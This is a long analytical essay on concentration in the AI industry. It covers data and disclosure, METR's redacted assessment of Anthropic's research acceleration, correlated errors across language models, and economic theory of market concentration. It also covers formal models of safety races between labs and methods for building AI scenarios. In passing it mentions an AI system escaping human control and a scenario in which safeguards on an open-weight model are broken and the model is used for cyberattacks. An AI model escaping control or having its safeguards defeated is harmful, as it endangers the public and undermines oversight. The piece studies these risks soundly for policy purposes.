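The simplest measure of data concentration is the share of a model's training material that comes from its few largest sources. Wan and colleagues score AI companies each year on how much they disclose, and 20 of their 100 indicators concern data. They ask each company to name its five largest sources by volume for each of five kinds of data: public datasets, usage data, licensed data, newly commissioned human work and synthetic data. If the answers included volumes, analysts could calculate a top-five concentration ratio for each kind. Comparing several companies' lists would also show how much they rely on the same sources.

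Training data is among the subjects on which companies disclose least. Open-weight models do not supply the missing information. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of the sixteen notable open releases it examined included the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source. There are exceptions elsewhere, such as a Swiss public consortium that released its national model's data along with its weights and training code.

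Restrictions on crawling are easier to observe. Many websites publish a file called robots.txt, which specifies the pages that crawlers (programs that copy web pages automatically) may copy. A researcher can download these files from a large sample of sites and count how many disallow a given developer's crawler. The researcher should weight the count by how much text each site supplies. Suppose that 50 sites out of 1,000 supply half of all the text, in equal amounts, and that only 20 sites, all among those 50, disallow the crawler. Then 2% of sites disallow it, but they supply 20% of the text.

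Even a weighted count has two weaknesses. The file is only a request, which a crawler can ignore. It also doesn't affect earlier copies, so a company that copied a site years ago still has the text, while a newcomer who obeys the file can't get it. New restrictions can therefore increase concentration even if they apply equally to everyone.

Exclusive licences would be the clearest evidence of data concentration, since they allow only one company to use the data. Developers have bought licences from news publishers and online platforms, but Wan and colleagues report that outsiders know little about these contracts, including their total cost. Their indicators cover the largest licensors and the payment terms, but not whether a licence is exclusive. A licence open to everyone could also favour large companies if few others can afford it. Legal risk also favours large companies. Anthropic paid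 $1.5 billion to settle one copyright lawsuit, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, which is more than most new developers could pay.

Another concern is a feedback loop in which a popular product collects more data from its users, the data improve the product, and the better product attracts more users. Search engines are the standard example. *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (Mitra, Cramer and Gurevich, 2024) explains that clicks on search results give the company a rough signal of which results were useful, and that modern search engines depend heavily on such signals. Chatbots may weaken the loop because someone who gets a direct answer often clicks on nothing, so the company has to infer from the person's next message whether the answer was good. According to the paper, the methods for doing this were not yet adequate in 2024.

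To measure the loop for a chatbot, an analyst would need to know how many conversations the developer receives, how many it uses for training, and how much the model improves as a result. Companies often publish user numbers, and Wan and colleagues ask about the use of conversations in training. The improvement is hardest to establish because it requires training the model with and without the users' data and comparing the results, which only the developer can do. Without that comparison, an analyst can't tell whether a company with many users and a good model owes its position to the loop or to having more compute.

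The loop can also work by shrinking the public supply of data. Sites such as Wikipedia and Stack Exchange provide much of the material that search engines and chatbots use, and they depend on visits from readers. When people get answers without visiting, these sites lose support and may publish less. Private conversation logs would then become more valuable relative to public text, even if developers collected no more of them.

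### Who knows what AI systems can do

"Information concentration" can mean that few parties hold the knowledge about AI systems, or that many people rely on few systems for their information and decisions. The transparency index is relevant to the first meaning. Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies for the 2025 edition. Seven companies reported on their own practices, and the researchers gathered public information about the other six. A company's score is essentially the number of indicators, out of 100, on which it discloses enough. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) was still reporting the 2025 edition as current in October 2026.

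The average was 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Exame advises caution about the fall because the researchers changed their indicators and added new companies. The new companies can't fully explain the fall, since Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14, with smaller losses at Google, Anthropic and Amazon. The new indicators might explain some of these losses. Growing secrecy is clearer when a company stops publishing a specific fact. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

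IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which sell mainly to businesses, raise the overall average with a mean score of 78. The other ten companies average about 30. Seven of those ten, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, form a middle group that averages 36.

The index weights all its indicators equally, but some omissions matter more than others for judging what a model can do. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests used to evaluate its models. A model trained on the test questions can score well through memorization, so without this information an outsider can't tell how much of a high score reflects ability.

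METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, got a much closer look at one developer for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. From 12 August to 29 October, METR's researchers studied internal test scores, records of compute and algorithmic efficiency, and staff surveys, and held about 15 interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, again with a lot of uncertainty.

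Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind these conclusions. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic, which had the right to redact it, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. As Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR could still tell readers what access it had received, that Anthropic had removed material, and whether the findings depended on that material, which they did. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

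METR also compared a risk report that Anthropic had published in August with a private version and found that the public report understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The difference is evidence about information concentration, because outsiders with only the public version would have reached a less accurate view.

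Anthropic argues that the missing evidence is commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. The trade-off is real, since publication would spread knowledge about AI more evenly but might also speed up AI development. Anthropic's argument is weaker when applied to a public body that promises not to publish the evidence. In a letter to a British House of Commons committee on 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused to provide the unredacted report and accepted that this makes METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day that commercial sensitivity does not rule out confidential disclosure, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

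### When many people rely on the same models

If thousands of employers, banks and hospitals rely on AI models, it matters whether the models make the same mistakes. Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" when many decision-makers use the same algorithm, or different algorithms that behave alike. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan formalised the idea in 2021. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), they showed that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each decision-maker yet leave society worse off than independent, less consistent judgements would, because the failures are correlated.

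Suppose ten employers screen the same 1,000 qualified applicants, and each employer's model wrongly rejects 20% of them. If all ten use the same model, the same 200 people fail to get an interview anywhere. If the ten models err independently, the chance that all of them reject a particular applicant is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million, so almost certainly every applicant gets at least one interview. The employers make 2,000 wrong rejections in both cases. An auditor who checked only one employer would find a 20% error rate either way and miss the difference.

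Real models probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose each model misreads the CVs of the same 100 applicants and makes its other 100 errors independently. Those 100 applicants get no interviews, and nearly everyone else gets at least one. Adding more employers with similar models would not help those 100 applicants.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, simulated such a market with real CVs and job descriptions. Each employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If *n* employers ranked applicants at random, the share with no interview would be (1 − 0.25)^*n*, which is 5.6% for ten employers and 0.3% for twenty. When each of twenty employers instead used a language model picked at random from a set, about 20% of applicants got no interview. Some of that gap is legitimate, because good models should agree to reject unsuitable applicants.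 The simulation measures the models' overall agreement without separating out shared errors.

To measure error more directly, Kim and colleagues used multiple-choice questions with known answers. For each pair of models, they looked only at the questions that both got wrong. On HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, they had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions. The average pair chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random choices among three wrong answers would match 33% of the time. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the average pair matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

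Models from the same company or with the same base architecture tended to share more errors. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even when different companies made them. An employer who switches to another company's best model may therefore gain less diversity than expected. Shared errors also distort estimates of what AI can do, because developers often use one model to grade another. A grader that makes the same mistake as the model it is grading marks the wrong answer as correct. Kim and colleagues found that grader models systematically overrated models less accurate than themselves.

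*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar pattern in forecasting. It compares forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were already known. A forecast's error is the probability the model gave to "yes" minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between pairs of models. Some models may have seen some of the outcomes in their training data. A more basic problem with treating these correlations as evidence of monoculture is that forecasters who share no data or methods can also have correlated errors, because a surprising event makes them all wrong in the same direction. For example, two forecasters who give every question a 50% chance always have identical errors, so the correlation is 1.

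The same problem affects studies of multiple-choice questions, as Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, point out. Their criticism carries extra weight because Raghavan helped to formalise monoculture and Garg is a co-author of the study by Kim and colleagues. They argue that "too much" agreement means nothing until someone specifies how much to expect. A common baseline assumes that two models with accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂ should both be right or both be wrong on a share of questions equal to

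*p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂).

If two models are each 70% accurate and their errors are independent, the baseline expects them to be both right or both wrong on 58% of questions. But suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and each model gets 95% of the easy ones and 45% of the hard ones right, which is still 70% overall. Even if the models are independent on each question, they agree on 90.5% of the easy ones and 50.5% of the hard ones, for an average of 70.5%. Compared with the baseline, the extra 12.5 percentage points would look like evidence of monoculture.

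Jo and colleagues therefore added difficulty to the baseline using item response theory, a method from educational testing. The probability that model *j* gets item *i* right is σ(*a*ᵢθⱼ + *d*ᵢ), where θⱼ is the model's ability, *d*ᵢ reflects how easy the item is, *a*ᵢ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and σ converts the result into a probability. When they applied this to the same two leaderboards, most of the excess correlation disappeared, and some of it became slightly negative.

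That does not prove that the models are independent, because the method estimates difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model has the same blind spot, the questions it affects look hard. Jo and colleagues demonstrated this by analysing OpenAI's models alone, which looked uncorrelated even though they probably share much of their design and training. As they added other companies' models, the correlation among OpenAI's models emerged. For HELM as a whole, they can't tell whether the models are independent or so similar that their correlation doesn't show in the data. They also proved that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

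The right baseline depends on what the measurement is for. A rejected applicant doesn't care whether ten models failed because the CV was hard to read or because the models had similar training data, so the relevant number is the raw rate at which all of them fail together. An employer or regulator deciding whether changing suppliers would help needs to know how much the models fail together beyond what difficulty explains, a measure that Jo and colleagues show is fragile.

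### Private data and unreleased models

All these measures depend on what companies publish or what outsiders can test. A transparency score can show that a company has not described its training data, but not what the data are. xAI's score of 14 would be the same whether or not the company had valuable private data that its competitors lacked. A count of public websites also excludes company documents, medical records and users' conversations.

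Studies of shared errors don't weight models by use, so a model with a hundred users counts as much as one with a hundred million. An analyst would need to know which institutions use which model to estimate how many people a shared error would affect, but companies disclose little about usage. Connections between models can also be hidden. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and they knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two.

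Leaderboards omit unreleased models. METR's assessment included three that Anthropic had finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model had put the acceleration at 1.7 times the earlier rate, and METR's estimate rose to 1.9 after it included newer, unreleased models. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that, apart from one jump, the pace had not changed. METR's figures cover only Anthropic, so they do not show how far OpenAI's or Google DeepMind's internal models are ahead of their public ones.

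## What concentration does and does not imply about harm and benefit

Inferring higher prices or greater danger from a high Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) requires a theory, and economists have argued about one such theory since the 1950s. Mason and Bain's structure-conduct-performance approach predicts high profits and poor value for customers in industries with few sellers, because a few firms can more easily avoid undercutting each other. Bain compared 42 American manufacturing industries in 1951 and found higher profits where the eight largest firms had more than 70% of sales. Other economists later used regressions to estimate how much profits or prices differ on average between more and less concentrated industries.

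Harold Demsetz argued in 1973 that concentration and high profits would also appear together if some firms were better than others. A firm with lower costs or a better product wins customers, which raises concentration, and it earns more without any collusion. Demsetz reasoned that if large firms were keeping prices high, small firms in the same industry would profit too. He found that large firms earned more in concentrated industries than elsewhere, but small firms did not. A leading AI developer's market share could likewise come from a better model, its competitors' difficulty in getting chips, or both.

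### What the HHI implies about prices

There is one well-known case in which the HHI translates directly into profit margins. In Cournot competition, each firm chooses how much to sell, taking its competitors' quantities as given, and the price *P* depends on the total quantity *Q*. If firm *i* sells *q*ᵢ units that cost *c*ᵢ each, its profit is (*P* − *c*ᵢ)*q*ᵢ. It increases its sales until one more unit would add nothing to that profit:

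*P* + *q*ᵢ*P*′(*Q*) − *c*ᵢ = 0.

Here *P*′(*Q*) is the change in price when total sales rise by one unit, which is negative. Rearranging and dividing by *P* gives the firm's margin, the part of the price that exceeds its cost:

(*P* − *c*ᵢ) / *P* = −*q*ᵢ*P*′(*Q*) / *P* = *s*ᵢ / ε.

In this equation *s*ᵢ is the firm's share of total sales, as a fraction, and ε is the price elasticity of market demand, or the percentage by which total sales fall when the price rises by 1%. Multiplying each firm's margin by its share and adding up the results gives

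Σ *s*ᵢ(*P* − *c*ᵢ) / *P* = Σ *s*ᵢ² / ε = *H* / ε,

where *H* is the HHI on a scale from 0 to 1.

Menlo Ventures' spending figures imply an *H* of at least 0.277. With an illustrative elasticity of 1.1, the average margin is 0.277 / 1.1, or about 25%. It would be 14% with an elasticity of 2 and 55% with an elasticity of 0.5, so the result depends as much on the elasticity as on *H*. An elasticity of 1.1 is close to what Demirer and colleagues found when a single host changed its price. But their estimate includes customers switching between hosts, and the formula requires the response of the whole market, which nobody has measured well.

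The same model shows why Demsetz's objection is so damaging to the regressions. Suppose the price is 100 minus the total quantity, and two firms each have costs of 40 per unit. Each sells 20 units, the price is 60 and the HHI is 5,000. If one firm cuts its costs to 25 per unit, it sells 30 units and the other sells 15. The HHI rises to about 5,560, but the price falls to 55. If the two original firms merge instead, the HHI rises to 10,000 and the price to 70. Total profits rise in both cases, so a study comparing profits with concentration would find the same pattern whether customers gained or lost.

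Costs, demand and barriers to entry determine both concentration and prices, so a correlation between the two does not show what would happen to one if a regulator changed the other. Richard Schmalensee reviewed the regressions in 1989 and accepted them as descriptions of industries but not as estimates of cause and effect. Most economists who study competition now estimate demand and costs within a single market instead.

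The formula also fails under Bertrand competition, in which firms choose prices rather than quantities. If several firms supply identical products at the same cost and each can serve every customer, any of them can take the whole market by charging slightly less than the others. They undercut each other until the price equals the cost, so the margin is zero whatever their market shares are. A market with an *H* of 0.277 could therefore have an average margin of 25% or zero, depending on how its firms compete.

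Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, judged that competition between leading AI developers was close to this second kind. In blind comparisons, users preferred OpenAI's best model to Google's only about 55% of the time, and many observers thought prices barely covered the cost of running the models. Yet at the end of 2023, OpenAI's and Microsoft's products, which used the same models, together received 69% of spending on generative AI. A regulator who applied the Cournot formula to those shares would have predicted large margins.

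### Why low prices may not last

Prices that only cover running costs leave nothing to pay for training, which is the main reason Korinek and Vipra expect AI markets to become more concentrated. Training a frontier model is a large fixed cost, while serving one more customer costs little, so the average cost falls as a developer grows. A simple extension of the Cournot model shows how this limits the number of firms. If *n* equal firms share total revenue *R*, each has revenue of *R* / *n* and a margin of 1 / (*n*ε), which leaves *R* / (*n*²ε) to cover its fixed costs *F*. The market can therefore support at most

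*n* = √(*R* / (ε*F*))

firms. With revenue of $100 billion, an elasticity of 1.1 and fixed costs of $10 billion per firm, that is three firms. If fixed costs were $2.5 billion, it would be six. Concentration rises if training costs grow faster than the market, and Korinek and Vipra considered it unclear which would grow faster.

Korinek and Vipra compare AI with the digital platforms of the early 2000s, where many companies lost money for years until a few survivors could charge monopoly prices. The comparison is imperfect, because a social network becomes more useful as more people join, whereas a person who uses ChatGPT gains little when others do. Korinek and Vipra add that, unlike the platforms, an AI developer with better internal models can use them to build the next generation faster, so its lead could keep growing unless further progress becomes harder quickly enough to offset this.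 They also worry about cloud and software companies combining with AI developers, since the combined company could deny competitors computing power or customers. Such a combination can also lower prices, because the combined company adds a single markup instead of two.

Monopolists sell less than competing firms would. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, point out that this could be good for society if each additional use of AI harms people other than the buyer and seller. Standard price theory leaves out this possible advantage of monopoly.

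### Whether more rivals mean less caution

Companies that compete hard on price may also compete by spending less time on safety. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, describe how companies could keep cutting back on safety until even the winner of the race barely benefits.

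*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turned the argument into a formal model in which *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, set by chance between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and ends in disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to every other team, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to every team.

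The mathematics is simplest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose all teams choose the same *s*, and one of them then reduces its safety by a small amount δ. Its chance of winning rises by δ / μ. Winning is worth *se* more to it than losing, so it gains δ*se* / μ. But it had a 1 / *n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case the lower safety costs it δ, for an expected loss of δ / *n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

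*se* / μ = 1 / *n*, so *s* = μ / (*en*),

or complete safety if μ / (*en*) is more than 1. With more teams, each is less likely to win and so has less to lose by being reckless, while the gain from moving ahead is as large as before.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. The table gives the probability of disaster that their formulas imply when enmity is 0.5. The higher μ is, the more winning depends on skill rather than on taking risks.

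| What each team knows | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 6, two teams | μ = 6, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 8.1% | 18.7% |

In this model, having more teams usually makes disaster more likely, but it makes disaster less likely when skill matters most and teams know only their own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and with five teams the winner is unlikely to be weak. Raising μ, the importance of skill relative to risk-taking, from 1 to 6 also changes the risk of disaster more than going from two teams to five. On this model, a regulator would learn more from finding out how much time a developer saves by skipping tests than from counting developers.

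Later work has questioned most of the original model's assumptions. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that a disaster in the model hurts all the teams equally. That may be right for an AI system that escapes human control, but not for a faulty product that ruins only its maker. *To regulate or not* (2019) assumes instead that the developer who skips precautions bears the risk, so a careful competitor can outlast a careless one. Customers in the original model also have no reason to prefer a safe product. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that liability and the commercial value of reliable systems can change how competition affects safety.

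Competition may even slow some firms down. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that a firm may release too early to gain a first-mover advantage, or wait too long to learn from a competitor's experience. Early release is more likely when the firms' technologies are more alike.

Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model has a single round, so no team can slow down in response to another's restraint. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can adjust their speed continuously. When the danger is moderate, the same two firms could either race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other, so market structure alone is not enough to predict which they will do. Fudenberg and Koh also found that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain, whereas in the 2013 model the race is safest when no team knows anything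 about capabilities. The findings differ because firms that interact repeatedly can use information about capabilities to check that the other is holding back.

### Putting numbers on the race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives the most detailed estimates. Gan models the period from when AI automates machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, labs decide how much of their compute to use to make models more capable, while safety knowledge accumulates over time. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of every lab.

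Gan asks how much one more month of delay would have to reduce the danger before labs would accept it. If *N* labs followed a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, the answer would be *r*, the rate at which they discount future income. A lab that decides alone requires

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π,

where κ measures how much a month's lead improves a lab's odds of winning the market, and π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner. The first term is *N* times as large as under a common rule because each lab counts only its own share of the danger it adds. The second reflects the customers it can take from the others by arriving first. With Gan's values for three labs, the common rule requires a reduction of 0.25% a month and a racing lab requires 8.3%.

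As a result, three racing labs get through the period in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, while labs under a common rule take 69 months with a 6% chance. The chance is 53% with two racing labs and 81% with four or five. If labs have equal market shares, the HHI falls from 5,000 with two labs to 3,333 with three and 2,500 with four. By the Cournot formula with an elasticity of 1.1, the margin would fall from 45% to 30% and then 23%. This fall in concentration therefore makes AI cheaper but, in Gan's model, more dangerous.

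The percentages rest on assumptions, not measurements. Gan took the 75% and the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and chose the value of κ that made three labs race at the assumed speed. The direction of the effect is better supported than its size, but the direction also depends on assumptions. If each additional lab adds its own fixed amount of danger, labs may slow down as their number grows, although the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

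*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a different way. In its model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. But giving each firm more resources can raise or lower the risk, depending on how many firms there are. A merger that also attracted new investment might therefore lose some of the safety benefit of having fewer firms.

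In Gan's model, the risk can also change while the number of labs stays the same. If all three labs published their research findings immediately, none could get ahead of the others, and they would slow down to the pace of the common rule. In practice, labs publish with delays, keep some research private, and have foreign competitors who can read what they publish. The model also leaves out people who would use published research to do harm. Even so, it shows that an HHI of 3,333 can go with very different levels of risk.

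### The dangers of having few controllers

Vipra and Korinek accept that competition can lead developers to neglect safety, and that a government can monitor a few developers more easily than many. But they argue that concentration could also be dangerous. Monopoly profits would let a leading company buy more chips and hire more researchers, so it might reach dangerous capabilities sooner than a group of smaller competitors. The company could also cut off businesses that had built products on its model. In the longer run, they expect that whoever controlled AI able to do any cognitive work would gain unprecedented power over the economy, politics and society.

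We can't rely on regulation to remove these dangers, because a concentrated industry has the money and the motive to influence it. Vipra and Korinek report that Google and Microsoft lobbied the European Union to regulate the companies that use general-purpose models rather than those that make them. Strict rules can also favour large companies, which can spread the cost of compliance over more sales. A safety law that drives out small developers would increase the lobbying power of those that remain. This argument is plausible, but the evidence for it consists of examples that don't show how much stronger the rules would have been with more competitors.

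Concentration also creates single points of failure. Whether concentration is more dangerous overall depends on how failures cause harm. Suppose each developer has a 1% chance of a serious failure in a given year, independently of the others. If one failure anywhere is enough for a catastrophe, as in Gan's model, the risk is 1% with one developer and 9.6% with ten. If a failure instead affects only the developer's own customers, the average number of people affected is the same whether one developer serves everyone or ten serve a tenth each. But if hospitals and banks can cover for each other until too many fail at once, the harm grows faster than the number of people affected. If it grows with the square of that number, expected harm is about nine times as high with one developer as with ten.

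So a person can consistently want fewer developers to reduce the risk of losing control of AI, and more developers to reduce the risk of widespread outages. The calculation probably overstates the protection that ten developers would provide, because Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

Vipra and Korinek conclude that governments should keep the market open to new competitors and regulate the leading developers much like public utilities. In 2024 they added that if AI becomes dangerous enough, governments may have to sacrifice some competition for safety.

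### What 272 experts expected

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that asked experts about both concentration and competition. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or rights.

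If governments and companies took no new measures, the experts on average gave "power centralization" an 18.0% chance of causing a catastrophe (95% confidence interval 12.1% to 24.8%). They gave "competitive dynamics", meaning a race that leads to the release of unsafe systems, a 16.6% chance (12.0% to 21.6%). The intervals overlap too much to rank one risk above the other. Both were among the five most severe of the 24 risks, so the panel saw serious danger in both a concentrated industry and a competitive one.

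The experts were more optimistic about controlling competition than power centralization. They expected that practical, cost-effective efforts by governments and companies would reduce the risk from competitive dynamics to 7%, but the risk from power centralization only to 11%. One participant called power centralization "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", since the companies that develop AI are often best placed to benefit from it. Saeri and colleagues caution that a risk may fall further simply because it started higher, but that can't explain this difference because competitive dynamics started slightly lower. However, participants received only a brief description of the efforts and may have imagined quite different policies.

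There are good reasons not to treat the 18% as a forecast. The participants were specialists in AI risk, not proven forecasters, and specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than the best forecasters do. Some had volunteered, and only 20% of those invited directly or by a colleague took part. Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. The definition of power centralization also included inequality and an unfair distribution of benefits. Both a $100 billion loss and the collapse of democracy counted as catastrophes.

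A more basic limit here is that nobody asked the experts how the risk would change if the industry were more or less concentrated. An expert could give power centralization 18% and still think that breaking up the largest company would make no difference, for instance because they were mainly worried about governments.

### Evidence that could identify a cause

To find out what concentration causes, a researcher needs a change in concentration that happened for reasons unrelated to the outcome. Economists often compare a market that a merger or a new competitor affected with a similar one that it did not, before and after the event:

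effect = (change in the affected market) − (change in the comparison market).

Subtracting the second change removes trends that both markets share, such as cheaper chips. Language models mostly sell worldwide, so there is no unaffected country for comparison, but a researcher could compare different uses instead. When a strong open-weight model for programming appears, the researcher could check whether closed models popular with programmers become cheaper relative to those used mainly for translation. This comparison would work only if the two prices had moved together beforehand.

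Safety is harder to study because outsiders rarely see the relevant decisions. A useful measure would be how long a developer tests a model before release, compared with how long it had planned to. If developers regularly cut testing short after a competitor's surprise release, that would be direct evidence for the race model. Planned dates matter because a technical advance can lead several companies to release models at once without any reacting to the others. Only the developers, or evaluators with access to their records, have those dates.

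Such data could test Gan's model, which predicts that if every lab had to spend 25% of its compute on safety, up from 5%, labs would offset part of the benefit by raising their spending on capability research from 50% to 75%. Gan also predicts that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, will not slow development, because it requires safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. Figures on how labs divide their compute, which Anthropic has proposed that developers publish, would help to check both predictions. Comparing the pace of development before and after the accord would not be enough to test the second, since much else changed in the same months.

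Experiments can vary the number of competitors directly. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game in which two or more companies choose each round between a safe step, which costs money and moves them forward by 1, and an unsafe step, which moves them forward by 1.5 but raises their own risk of a setback. Randomly assigning players to small and large groups would isolate the effect of group size on caution. However, the players have far less at stake than an AI company. The designers also choose how dangerous an unsafe step is, which is one of the main things people disagree about in real AI development.

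## How AI scenarios are built

Researchers can't experiment on the AI industry of 2030, so to compare a concentrated future with a competitive one, they have to describe both. Scenario writers mostly do this in one of three ways. They take two uncertainties with two outcomes each and combine them into four futures, they combine many factors and discard the combinations that make no sense, or they write a single storyline with dated events.

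### Crossing two uncertainties

In the two-axis method, a group of experts starts by listing factors that could shape the future. They judge how much each factor matters and how uncertain it is, then choose two "critical uncertainties", which are factors that rank high on both. They pick two opposite outcomes for each one. The combinations of these outcomes form a grid with four cells, and the group writes a story for each cell about how the world gets there from the present.

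The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) builds four scenarios from two variables, the pace of AI progress and the development of workers' skills. In the most favourable scenario, Supercharged Progress, AI advances exponentially, people are ready to work with it and productivity soars. A second scenario has the same AI progress but a workforce that isn't ready. The other two combine slower AI progress with a workforce that is ready in one and not in the other.

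The two axes should be uncorrelated and the ends of each should be extreme opposites, according to *Advancing a responsible future quantum internet* (2025), a study that used such a grid for another technology. If a group chose AI capability and how widely people use AI as its axes, two of the four cells would contain most of the plausible futures, because more capable systems usually attract more users. The other two cells would look far-fetched, and the four scenarios would cover little more than one real uncertainty. A far-fetched cell can still be worth writing about, though. The Government Office for Science generally assumes that more capable AI will be more widely used, but warns that legal, cultural or organisational barriers could keep use low even if AI becomes very capable.

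A grid ensures that the stories differ, but not that they are useful. *Polyscene* gives the usual standards for a single scenario, which should be plausible, internally consistent and relevant to the decision, and should challenge the organisation's expectations. Some cells may not meet these standards. In *Polyscene*'s simplified version of Shell's 1972 exercise, the axes are whether the oil cartel stays united and whether war breaks out in the Middle East. Only two of the four cells become stories, because an analyst would learn less from the others.

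The Centre for Future Generations places its five AI scenarios on two such axes, speed of progress and centralisation of development. In Plateau, progress is gradual and development is decentralised. In Big AI, progress is moderate and a few American companies dominate. In Take-off, AI automates AI research and capabilities grow very quickly. Arms Race is about rivalry between the United States and China, and in Diplomacy a major AI incident slows development. In *Advanced AI*, which contains the full stories, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that the axes are not precisely defined and that each scenario's position is approximate.

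Each of the five scenarios has two endings. Plateau can end in A Bright Winter, in which AI is cheap and widely available and society has time to adapt. It can also end in Decentralised Mayhem, in which a research collective breaks the safeguards on an open-weight model and hackers use the result for a wave of cyberattacks. Which ending occurs depends on whether one very large training run succeeds and whether those safeguards hold, and neither factor is an axis of the grid. A future's position on the grid is therefore a poor guide to whether AI does more harm than good in it.

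### Combining many factors

The Centre for Future Generations built its scenarios by morphological analysis, although it uses a two-axis chart to explain them. This method starts with more than two factors, lists every combination of their outcomes and removes combinations whose outcomes are inconsistent with each other. With *n* factors that each have *k* possible outcomes, there are *k*ⁿ combinations.

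The Centre for Future Generations began with 25 factors and kept nine it judged to be as independent of each other as possible. It dropped job losses because they depend largely on how autonomous AI becomes, and a global economic crisis because it would matter mainly by limiting developers' funding. Each remaining factor was a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold, so the nine factors give 2⁹ = 512 combinations of answers.

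The researchers then looked for combinations of two or three answers to exclude. They ruled out an arms race between the United States and China without automated AI research, because they thought governments would not see AI as urgent enough. They also ruled out any future in which one developer is at least a year ahead of all others, the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one, and there is no international agreement. Any two of these conditions can be true together, but all three cannot if the front-runner is an American company.

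A third exclusion had a different purpose. The Centre left out futures with powerful open-weight models but no large-scale misuse, not because they were unlikely but because futures with misuse seemed more relevant to policy. Excluding a pair of answers removes a quarter of all combinations, and excluding a triplet removes an eighth. Since these three exclusions involve different questions, they leave

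512 × ¾ × ¾ × ⅞ = 252

combinations. The set therefore can't be used as evidence that powerful open-weight models lead to misuse, because its authors removed the cases in which they don't. The definition of "powerful" has also aged badly. It requires more than 10²⁷ training operations, but according to Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶, including some that advanced the frontier.

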